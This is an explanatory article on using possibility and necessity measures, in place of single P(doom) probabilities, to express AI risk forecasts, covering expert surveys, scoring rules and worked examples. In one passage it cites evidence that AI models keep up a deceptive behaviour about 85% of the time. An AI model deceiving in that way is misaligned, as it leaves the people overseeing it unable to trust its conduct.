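# Possibility and necessity measures as an alternative to single probabilities for AI risk forecasts

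## How AI risk is stated as a single probability, and what the number leaves out

Possibility theory is a mathematical theory of uncertainty that Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978 and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed further. Where probability theory gives an event one number, possibility theory gives it two: a degree of possibility, which is high when nothing known contradicts the event, and a degree of necessity, which is high when the available knowledge largely rules out the alternatives. Forecasts of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), and of when very capable AI will arrive, usually reach decision-makers as a single probability, which does not show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a different pair of measures, belief and plausibility, to address the same problem.

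The single number is nicknamed P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as the subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe for humanity, which usually means extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. The paper adds that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom).

### Confidence as a number

The probability that a fair coin lands heads describes a frequency: about half of a thousand tosses will be heads, and anyone can repeat the tosses to check. The twenty-first century can't be repeated, so a probability of AI catastrophe has to mean something else. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats a subjective probability as a statement about an assessor's beliefs, given the assessor's knowledge. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) summarises the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's view that a probability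 expresses a person's dispositions to bet. On this view, someone who puts an event at 10% will buy or sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens.

Following the laws of probability protects a person from sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 10% and no catastrophe at 80%, and so sells a ticket that pays a dollar if catastrophe happens for 10 cents and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't for 80 cents. A bettor can buy both tickets for 90 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. The seller can prevent this by making the two probabilities add up to 100%. The laws require very little beyond this kind of consistency, so one person may coherently hold 95% and another 1% on the same question.

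Forecasters usually use calibration as an outside check on their probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 17% probability happen about 17% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against the use of P(doom), points out that calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record, not of a single estimate. A single forecast of 17% is consistent with the event either happening or not happening.

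A forecaster's record can also be scored. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and lower totals are better. If a forecaster's real degree of belief is q, the expected penalty for announcing p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe, at least if that belief is a single number. The logarithmic score also rewards honest reporting but is much harsher at the extremes. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

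A cost-benefit calculation also needs a single probability. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of whatever the decision-maker cares about, and a safeguard that uses up 50 units would prevent it entirely. The safeguard is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is 10%, since the expected loss is 100 units, but not if it is 1%, since the expected loss is then only 10. With a probability for each danger, an official can also compare AI with pandemics or asteroids on one scale and see whether opinion has moved since last year. This convenience is a good part of why people keep stating AI risk as a single number.

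### The figures in 2026

Much of the current evidence comes from a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its members are AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers separately for two scenarios, one where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant (slow progress) and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks (rapid progress). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The study drew on 272 experts in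 late 2025 and covered 24 kinds of AI risk.

| Event | By | Estimate of | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, given slow progress | 2100 | Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 2% |
| The same, given rapid progress | 2100 | Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 10% |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 62% |
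| Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, without new safeguards | 2030 | Mean expert, Saeri and colleagues | 21.5% |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from the events they describe. For 2030 the institute's median expert put the death of a tenth of humanity at 0.08% given slow progress and 1% given rapid progress, while the Delphi panel put "catastrophe" above 10% for 18 of its 24 risks. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, far above the Delphi threshold of 1 million, and the Delphi panel's definition also allowed a purely financial loss to qualify. *Stop talking about p(doom)* criticizes the same problem in ordinary debate, where one label covers several events whose probabilities could be very different.

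The figures also depend on what people do about the danger. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the mean estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Any such estimate includes a forecast of how governments and companies will respond, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which response the forecaster assumed.

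Saeri and colleagues say their numbers "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They give the 21.5% a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which describes how far the panel's average might shift with a different sample of experts. The interval doesn't measure how much any of the experts knew, and a thousand people guessing independently would produce a narrower one. Yet they also observe that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would probably require mitigation. Readers who apply such a threshold to the panel's numbers can easily treat a summary of belief as a measured hazard rate.

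Timelines are stated in a similar way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert sees an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100, with 2050 as the median year if it comes; the superforecasters' median year is 2047. Strictly, the 80% is the chance that most of the panel will one day agree that such AI exists. The institute had to revise its first report on the panel after readers noticed that it had presented the answers to a question of this type as plain probabilities, as recorded in the discussion beneath its *Introducing LEAP*.

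The panel collects written reasons as well as percentages. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. Very little of that material accompanies the medians.

### Two earlier attempts at agreement

The institute had tried before to find out whether argument would bring such numbers together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded participants for persuading one another. At the end the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe from AI that kills over a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. (The larger figures in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 20% and 9% for catastrophe and 6% and 1% for extinction, cover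 every cause together, and are easy to mistake for figures about AI.)

A smaller study followed in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) for eight weeks of reading, written debate and moderated calls. The participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

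The study's abstract gives the median forecasts from the end of the project, which were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Lohn gives the medians from the start, 25% and 0.10%, and describes a 250-fold difference.

The choice between median and mean affects the gap between the two groups more than the eight weeks did. The final medians differ by a factor of about 170, but the means, 23.8% and 0.46%, differ by a factor of only about 50. The sceptics' opening estimates also ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, a factor of about thirty million, within a group summarised by a single median of 0.10%. The people at the two ends of that range were probably not reporting the same kind of judgement.

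The comparison "20% against 0.12%" leaves out what Rosenberg and colleagues found about the disagreement. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of it. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them citing the policy response to AI. The remaining disagreement was mostly a difference of outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fate of many less intelligent species after humans arrived. When asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar estimates, with medians of 40% and 30%.

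### A fair coin and an unknown match

Two bets illustrate what a single probability leaves out. One is on the toss of a coin that everyone knows is fair. The other is on a match between two teams the bettor knows nothing about, where a draw is impossible. Most people would say 50% in both cases, and an expected-value calculation would treat the two figures the same way.

Evidence affects the two probabilities differently. If the coin lands heads in eight of ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 50%. Suppose the bettor starts by treating every strength of the first team, from never winning to always winning, as equally likely. If that team then wins eight of ten matches, the probability that it wins the next one rises to (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. The probabilities of long runs also differ before any tosses or matches take place. Ten heads in a row have a probability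 of 1 in 1,024, while ten straight wins for the unknown team have a probability of 1 in 11. Probability theory can represent this difference by spreading belief over the team's possible strengths, but the single figure of 50% for one match leaves it out.

Risk analysts call the coin's uncertainty aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance in the process itself and more study will not reduce it. Uncertainty about the teams is largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. Lohn illustrates both with a die that has some faces hidden. Uncertainty about which face will land on top is aleatory, while uncertainty about what is written on the hidden faces is epistemic. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) makes a similar division, using dice that each have their own probabilities when nobody knows which die is in play. It argues that ordinary probability suits only the aleatory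 part.

Most practical questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. Lohn cites evidence that AI models keep up a deceptive behaviour about 85% of the time, a frequency that researchers can measure again. Nobody knows when a model would begin to deceive in earnest or what society would then do, and Lohn expects this epistemic uncertainty to dominate the subject for some time.

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or even the list of outcomes. The economist Frank Knight separated calculable risk from uncertainty in 1921, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) holds that frontier AI presents something worse than Knight's uncertainty, a condition in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 10% probability has to give the other 90% to everything else, including developments that nobody has thought of. The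 figure does not show how much of that 90% is based on reasons to expect safety.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments acting on such forecasts, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster has only three ways to supply one.

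The first method is induction from similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, the past accidents of comparable drivers, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20%. For extinction through AI, the candidate classes include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. The two authors argue that none of these is much help in estimating the chance of building superintelligent AI or of losing control of it.

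The second basis for a probability is deduction from a theory. Deduction and induction together work for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate the energy at which an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory covers technical progress and politics. The remaining basis is personal judgement, backed by the forecaster's record. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' extinction estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the written reasons contained much the same speculation that ordinary people engage in.

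The essay uses a thought experiment to illustrate how hard it is to tell from a track record which forecaster to trust. One forecaster always knows and reports the true probability. Another also knows it but never reports less than 1%, and so overstates the probability of every rarer danger, perhaps by a factor of thousands. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

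Those figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer separate sets of questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is under 1%, so most of the noise cancels. A rough calculation for the logarithmic score then gives a requirement of around a hundred thousand questions, including about a thousand on events rarer than 1%. The claim that scoring cannot detect the fault is therefore too strong in general, but it holds for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a thousand comparable dangers to score.

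Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts err on the high side. People who fear AI are more likely to work on it or to forecast it, and forecasters torn between several figures have an incentive to report a high one, because a mistaken 0% carries an infinite penalty. The essay deliberately leaves aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, on the view that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. A reader commenting on the essay asks why, if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably make the danger worse.

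The Cosmos Institute essay argues that the outcome can't show a single probability of AI catastrophe to be wrong. If a London merchant of the 1660s had doubled his estimate of child mortality, the parish registers would have exposed the error, but a 30% chance of AI catastrophe is consistent with both a good outcome and a bad one. Some critics of these estimates think the danger is large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own estimate the essay reports as 95% or more, objects in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that asking people for off-the-cuff numbers makes the numbers look more important than they are.

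Defenders of single probabilities reply that the alternative is usually an adjective, which is worse. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%, and a policymaker who calls a danger "negligible" has made an estimate without stating its size. This is a fair point, but people can also disagree about what a number implies. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered her P(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism, which bewildered experts.

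A better defence is that a forecaster who gives a number is committed to revising it as evidence arrives. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical forecaster who puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance that a certain sign will appear by 2030. If the sign appears, the estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the present estimate: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. In 2030 everyone will be able to see whether the sign appeared and whether the forecaster revised the estimate as promised. Shorter-term forecasts can be checked sooner. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI models reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

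Short-term questions can correct a forecaster to a limited extent. They test the forecaster's picture of the next few years, but not the probability given for 2100, and most of the evidence on human forecasting skill concerns questions that resolve within two years. One of the best test questions that the 22 participants could devise would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

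Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can have a probability. They call their case empirical and allow that better evidence could in theory overturn it. They also cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same probability can have different implications for a policymaker. The implications depend, among other things, on how sound the evidence is and how widely reasonable opinions vary. They think that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on weak evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk vary widely, but a policymaker who receives only "10%" learns about neither problem.

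## Possibility and necessity measures defined

Giving rain a 30% probability means giving dry weather 70%. Possibility theory does not link an event and its opposite in this way. A person who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather can treat both rain and dry weather as entirely possible and neither as certain. Evidence against rain lowers the possibility of rain and raises the certainty of dry weather.

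### Surprise, tall people and a pair of measures

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle worked out the idea first. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949), he rejected the use of probabilities as weights in decisions, as Earl and Littleboy recount in *Potential Surprise and Choice* (2014). He replaced probability with a degree of potential surprise, which is how surprised a person would be if an outcome happened, given their present view of the world. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, uses a scale from 0, for an outcome with no obstacle to it, to 10, for one that seems impossible. An entrepreneur considering a $5,000 investment might assign a surprise of 3 to losing $10,000 and 4 to gaining $25,000. These figures don't have to add up to a fixed total, because a person can disbelieve in any number of outcomes at once.

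Shackle later set out the idea as a list of postulates, which Derbyshire reprints. Two numbers describe a person's belief in a hypothesis, the surprise they attach to it and the surprise they attach to its contradiction. When a hypothesis can come true in several ways, it is as surprising as the least surprising of them. In any complete list of rival answers, at least one must carry zero surprise, and all of them may. Anyone who fears a list is incomplete can add a "residual hypothesis", which covers every answer nobody has formulated.

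The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh reached a similar structure by studying vague words. He had earlier developed the theory of fuzzy sets, whose members belong to them by degrees. *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (Zadeh, 1978) gives heights of 170, 180 and 190 cm degrees of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 in the set of tall heights, based on how well each fits the word "tall". For a listener who knows only that John is tall, Zadeh uses the same numbers as degrees of possibility for John's height, so 170 cm is possible to degree 0.8. The set contains many heights, but John has only one, and "John is tall" restricts what it could be without setting a sharp cutoff.

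The paper's main example, "John is young", works the same way, using a formula. For an age u between 20 and 30, the degree is 1 − 2((u − 20)/20)². An age of 28 therefore has a possibility of 0.68, which Zadeh rounds to 0.7.

Zadeh also compares possibility with probability, using the number of eggs Hans eats for breakfast. Hans can easily eat one, two, three or four eggs, so each number has a possibility of 1, and the degree then falls steadily to 0.2 at eight. The probability that he eats exactly three is only 0.1, because he usually eats two. A high possibility therefore doesn't imply a high probability. But the degrees for Hans measure how easily he could do something, while Shackle's measure how far a person's knowledge counts against an outcome. Dubois and Prade point out this difference in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, and forecasts require Shackle's sense. Zadeh called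 some of his paper's definitions provisional and thought it would take a great deal of empirical work to learn how people combine possibilities.

The 1978 paper defines the possibility of an event but not its necessity. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed the two measures as a pair in a 1988 book, according to their *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*. Spohn's *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* (2017) shows that the pair translates directly into Shackle's terms. If surprise runs from 0 to 1, an event's possibility is 1 minus the surprise at the event, and its necessity is the surprise at its opposite. The philosopher L. J. Cohen arrived at the same structure by thinking about courts of law, where a charge and its denial can't both be provable to any extent.

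### A missing parcel

A parcel has not arrived, and its recipient can think of four places where it might be: in the delivery van, still at the depot, with a neighbour, or somewhere else. A possibility distribution, π, gives each outcome a degree from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (nothing known speaks against it). Suppose the recipient's knowledge comes to this:

π(van) = 1, π(depot) = 0.7, π(neighbour) = 0.4, π(elsewhere) = 0.1

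The outcomes must exclude one another and together cover every case, which is why the list needs "elsewhere". The degrees need not add up to 1 (here they total 2.2), but at least one outcome should have degree 1, since the parcel must be somewhere. Such a distribution is normalised. If no outcome reaches 1, the distribution is subnormal, usually because some of the information behind it conflicts.

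The possibility of an event A is the highest degree that π gives to any outcome in which A happens:

Π(A) = max π(u), over all outcomes u in A

The necessity of A is 1 minus the possibility that A does not happen:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

The courier still has the parcel if it is in the van or at the depot. The possibility of this event is the larger of the two locations' possibilities, 1 and 0.7, so it is 1. The possibility that the parcel is with the neighbour or elsewhere is 0.4, so the necessity of the courier still having it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

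| Event | Outcomes it covers | Π | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is in the van | van | 1 | 0.3 |
| It is at the depot | depot | 0.7 | 0 |
| The courier still has it | van, depot | 1 | 0.6 |
| The courier no longer has it | neighbour, elsewhere | 0.4 | 0 |
| It is in the van or with the neighbour | van, neighbour | 1 | 0.3 |
| It is at the depot or with the neighbour | depot, neighbour | 0.7 | 0 |
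| It is in one of the three named places | van, depot, neighbour | 1 | 0.9 |
| It is somewhere | all four | 1 | 1 |

Possibility measures how consistent an event is with what the recipient knows, and necessity measures how far that knowledge implies the event. With a normalised distribution, an event can have a necessity above 0 only if its possibility is 1. A necessity of 0 means much less than a probability of 0. If the depot had a probability of 0, the parcel would certainly be somewhere else. The depot's necessity of 0 means only that nothing the recipient knows supports the depot in particular, and "not at the depot" has a necessity of just 0.3.

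### What the parts settle

Two rules allow the recipient to calculate with these degrees:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B))

The first follows from the definition, since the highest degree in two sets of outcomes combined is the higher of their two maxima. The second holds because "A and B" is false when either part is false. So N(A and B) is 1 minus the larger of Π(not A) and Π(not B), which is the smaller of N(A) and N(B). In the table, "the courier still has it" has a necessity of 0.6 and "in the van or with the neighbour" has 0.3. Both are true only if the parcel is in the van, which has a necessity of 0.3.

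The maximum rule is the most contestable part of the theory. Ten far-fetched ways of losing a parcel, each with degree 0.1, still have degree 0.1 together, whereas ten small probabilities would add up. Spohn observes that Shackle argued at length for the weaker claim that nobody can be surprised by both an event and its opposite, but did not really argue for the maximum rule.

A partial answer uses only comparisons. Suppose that whenever A is at least as possible as B, "A or C" is at least as possible as "B or C", for any event C. Let C be A. "A or A" is simply A, so A is at least as possible as "A or B". Adding an alternative can't make an event less possible, so A and "A or B" are equally possible, which is the maximum rule. According to Dubois and Prade, the philosopher David Lewis relied on this axiom in 1973, and Dubois later proposed it independently. *An Ordinal View of Independence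 with Application to Plausible Reasoning* (2013) states the full result, which is that possibility measures are the only functions with values from 0 to 1 that strictly agree with an ordering of this kind.

The dispute is then over whether to accept the axiom. Comparisons of probability obey it only when C overlaps with neither A nor B, and anyone who thinks that separate ways of going wrong add up will reject the version without that restriction.

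No such rule exists for Π(A and B). Each of these pairs consists of an event with possibility 1 and an event with possibility 0.7:

- "In the van" and "at the depot" can't both be true, so the possibility of both is 0.
- "In the van or with the neighbour" and "at the depot or with the neighbour" are both true only if the neighbour has the parcel, which has a possibility of 0.4.
- "The courier still has it" and "at the depot" are both true if the parcel is at the depot, which has a possibility of 0.7.

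Π(A) and Π(B) only set an upper limit on Π(A and B), which can't exceed the smaller of the two. It equals the smaller one when the events are what Zadeh calls noninteractive, a natural assumption for unrelated questions. Under that assumption, if rain tomorrow has a possibility of 0.5, then "the parcel is at the depot and it rains tomorrow" also has a possibility of 0.5.

In the same way, N(A) and N(B) give only a lower bound for N(A or B). "In the van" has a necessity of 0.3, while "with the neighbour" and "at the depot" each have a necessity of 0. "In the van or with the neighbour" still has a necessity of 0.3, but "in the van or at the depot" has a necessity of 0.6. The recipient can therefore be fairly sure that the courier has the parcel, either in the van or at the depot, without being sure that it is in the van or having any reason to favour the depot.

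### From complete knowledge to total ignorance

If the recipient sees the parcel in the van, the van has degree 1 and every other place has 0, which represents complete knowledge. The possibility and necessity of every event are then either both 1 or both 0, and the two measures add nothing to the statement that the parcel is in the van.

In total ignorance, every place has degree 1, so any event that covers some but not all places has Π = 1 and N = 0. Such a statement is vacuous because it rules nothing out and supports nothing.

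Many states lie between these extremes. Suppose a reliable tracking page proves that the courier has the parcel but doesn't show where it is. The van and the depot then have degree 1 and the other places 0. An event is possible if it includes at least one of the two remaining places, and necessary if it includes both. "In the van" has Π = 1 and N = 0, while "the courier has it" has 1 for both. The original distribution, with degrees of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, describes the beliefs of a recipient who has reasons to doubt some places but no proof against them.

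### Not ruling out too much

One distribution is at least as specific as another if it gives no outcome a higher degree. A more specific distribution excludes more, and so contains more information. Under the principle of minimal specificity, a forecaster should choose the least specific distribution that fits the evidence, so as not to rule out anything that the evidence doesn't. *Possibility theory, probability and fuzzy sets* describes this principle as underlying the whole theory.

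The principle can account for the degrees in the parcel example. Suppose the recipient has several clues, each of which supports some event to a certain degree. A clue that makes A certain to degree α requires only that N(A) be at least α. The least specific distribution that satisfies this requirement gives 1 to every outcome in A and 1 − α to every outcome outside it. Taking the lowest degree in each column then combines the clues:

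| Clue | Van | Depot | Neighbour | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the van, certain to degree 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Still with the courier, certain to degree 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| In one of the three named places, certain to degree 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All the clues together | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last row is the distribution from the example. Dubois and Prade point out that one can split any possibility distribution with finitely many degrees into clues like these, about nested sets of outcomes. Combining by the minimum can also fail. If one source is certain that the parcel is in the van and another is certain that it is at the depot, every place gets degree 0 and the result is subnormal.

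Minimal specificity has the awkward consequence that a statement that something is possible carries no information. Suppose someone tells the recipient only that the parcel may well be with the neighbour, so that Π(neighbour) must be at least 0.9. The remark rules nothing out, so the least specific distribution that meets this condition gives every place degree 1, which is total ignorance.

For observed data, Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, recommend the opposite of minimal specificity. The analyst takes the most specific distribution that still encloses the data and treats anything unobserved as impossible. This rule therefore excludes an event without precedent, whereas minimal specificity leaves it fully possible until there is some knowledge against it.

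### When the van turns out to be empty

The driver now phones to report that the parcel isn't in the van. The van drops to 0, which leaves 0.7 for the depot, 0.4 for the neighbour and 0.1 for elsewhere. No place has degree 1 any more, so the recipient has to revise the remaining degrees. Possibility theory has two main ways of doing this, and both start from the same equation, in which B is the news and Π(A | B) is the possibility of A given B:

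Π(A and B) = Π(A | B) ⋆ Π(B)

The star stands for either the product or the minimum. "Not in the van" had a possibility of 0.7 before the call. With the product, the recipient divides each remaining degree by 0.7, much as with probabilities. With the minimum, the degree x for the neighbour must satisfy min(x, 0.7) = 0.4, so x is 0.4. For the depot, min(x, 0.7) = 0.7, which holds for any x from 0.7 to 1. Under minimal specificity, the recipient chooses the highest value, 1.

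| Place | Before the call | After, by product | After, by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Depot | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| Elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

The depot's necessity was 0 before the call. After the call, it is 0.43 under the product rule and 0.6 under the minimum rule, so the choice of rule noticeably affects how sure the recipient should be.

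*Compiling Possibilistic Networks* (2012) credits the minimum rule to Hisdal in 1978 and to Dubois and Prade's book. The minimum rule is cruder than the product rule. New evidence either raises a degree to 1 or doesn't raise it at all, so the neighbour stays at 0.4 even though the strongest rival has been ruled out. Dubois and Prade acknowledge that the rule allows no gradual reinforcement.

Neither rule can raise the degree of an outcome that starts at 0. If the recipient had given "elsewhere" a degree of 0 and then learned that the depot and the neighbour didn't have the parcel either, that news would have had a possibility of 0 and the equation would not determine the new degrees. A forecaster who assigns 0 therefore makes a much stronger commitment than one who assigns 0.01.

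### Rather deep snow and unknown snow

A degree of possibility differs from a degree of truth, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a ranger measures 40 cm of snow on a mountain pass. The depth is certain, but "the snow is deep" is true only to a degree, perhaps 0.7. Further measurement will not change that 0.7, because it comes from the vagueness of the word "deep".

Suppose a walker who hasn't seen a mountain pass assigns a possibility of 0.7 to the statement "The snow on the pass is more than 30 cm deep." The statement is either true or false, and the 0.7 describes the walker's knowledge. If a ranger confirmed the statement, its possibility would become 1. *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013) makes the same assumption when it introduces possibility theory, namely that every proposition is totally true or totally false and only the information needed to decide is missing.

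The two kinds of degree also follow different arithmetic. In the usual form of fuzzy logic, if "deep" is true to degree 0.7, then "not deep" is true to degree 0.3, and "deep and not deep" takes the smaller value, 0.3, which is a tolerable description of a borderline case. But the snow can't be both more than 30 cm deep and not more than 30 cm deep, so for the walker that combination has a possibility of 0, whatever the possibility of each part. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces a long controversy in artificial intelligence research to confusion between degrees of belief and what logicians call "degrees of truth".

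Spohn thinks Zadeh's approach invites this mistake. People may hesitate over whether Konstanz, in Germany, is a town or a city, but no further information would settle the question, because the words are vague and Konstanz is a borderline case. Spohn therefore calls it "a serious intuitive confusion" to treat theories of uncertainty as a branch of theories of vagueness.

The objection holds for Konstanz, but it doesn't undermine Zadeh's step from "John is tall" to John's height. If the ranger tells the walker only that the snow is deep, the report is vague, but the snow still has a definite depth. The possibility distribution describes how possible each depth is, given the report. The theory doesn't depend on vague words, and the parcel example uses none. Spohn accepts that Dubois and Prade use "possibility" and "necessity" as neutral names for anything with the right formal structure.

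### Ranks and quantities

The parcel's degrees could be rankings or quantities. On an ordinal scale, only their order and the fixed end points 0 and 1 matter, so the recipient could replace 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 with their squares, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, without losing information.

The maximum and minimum rules pass this test, since the highest degree in any set of outcomes stays the highest after squaring. Ratios fail it, because the depot's degree is 1.75 times the neighbour's before squaring and about 3 times afterwards, so "nearly twice as possible" means nothing on an ordinal scale. Comparing the necessity of one event with the possibility of another can also fail. "In the van" has a necessity of 0.3, which is less than the neighbour's possibility of 0.4. After squaring, the necessity is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 and the possibility is 0.16, so the order has reversed. Such a comparison makes sense only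 if the scale also fixes which degree of necessity corresponds to which degree of possibility.

For the same reason, *Graphical readings of possibilistic logic bases* (2013) assigns conditioning by minimum to ordinal scales and conditioning by product to numerical ones. Dubois and Prade's 2015 survey distinguishes five kinds of scale, from a bare ranking to a full numerical scale:

| Scale | How it would describe the parcel | What it permits |
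|---|---|---|
| A bare ranking | van, then depot, then neighbour, then elsewhere | Comparing events, but not declaring an outcome impossible |
| A finite list of grades | "fully", "fairly", "barely" or "not" possible | Maximum, minimum and reversing the order |
| Powers of a fixed number | 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, with 0 for the impossible | Also multiplying and dividing, by adding and subtracting the exponents |
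| Numbers from 0 to 1, as ranks | 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, or any numbers in the same order | Maximum, minimum and reversing the order |
| Numbers from 0 to 1, as quantities | exactly 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 | Also products and ratios |

The scale of powers matches Spohn's ranking theory, which measures disbelief in whole numbers. On the full numerical scale, one can also interpret possibility and necessity as upper and lower probabilities.

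These limits matter for cost-benefit calculations, which multiply the probability of a loss by its size. An ordinal possibility of 0.1 could just as well have been 0.01, so using it in place of the probability gives a meaningless figure. A numerical possibility of 0.1 is a definite quantity, but it isn't a probability either.

Writing a degree as a decimal does not make it numerical. Shackle claimed that potential surprise had a true ratio scale, like length or weight, but offered only a rudimentary way of measuring it, based on the smallest differences in surprise that a person can notice. Spohn concludes that potential surprise remained, in effect, an ordinal notion. The same paper also objects that there is no clear theory of how to measure possibility and necessity, because it is unclear what quantity the numbers are supposed to measure.

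## What a degree of possibility means, and how it could be proved wrong

Suppose a traveller assigns a possibility of 0.7 to the next day's ferry being cancelled. The traveller knows of nothing that would prevent the ferry from sailing, so sailing has a possibility of 1. Cancellation then has a necessity of 0, and sailing has a necessity of 0.3. The rules for calculating these values don't determine what the traveller commits to by choosing 0.7. There are at least four answers, and they lead to different decisions.

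### Four readings of 0.7

Suppose a cancellation would cost the traveller €100, and a refundable booking that covers the whole loss costs €30 extra.

On one reading, 0.7 is an upper bound on the probability of cancellation. Dubois and Prade write this as N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A. The possibility distribution then represents the set of all probability measures that stay within these bounds for every event. Π(A) is the highest probability of A in this set, and N(A) is the lowest. The probability of cancellation could be anything from 0 to 0.7, so the expected loss could be anything from nothing to €70, and we can't tell from these numbers whether the refundable booking is worth €30.

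Dubois and Prade credit Giles with an early version of this reading and connect it to Walley's theory of upper and lower probabilities, which gives a bet two prices. The traveller will sell a ticket that pays €1 on cancellation for €0.70 or more, but will buy the same ticket only for €0, because the necessity of cancellation is zero. The traveller won't trade at prices between these two.

When there is plenty of data, the ceiling can come from observed frequencies. *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* (Dubois, Prade and Smets, 2001) builds it from a family of intervals around the most common value. If wave heights fell within one of these intervals on 95% of past days, a height at its edge gets a possibility of 0.05. Nobody has a comparable record for an unprecedented event.

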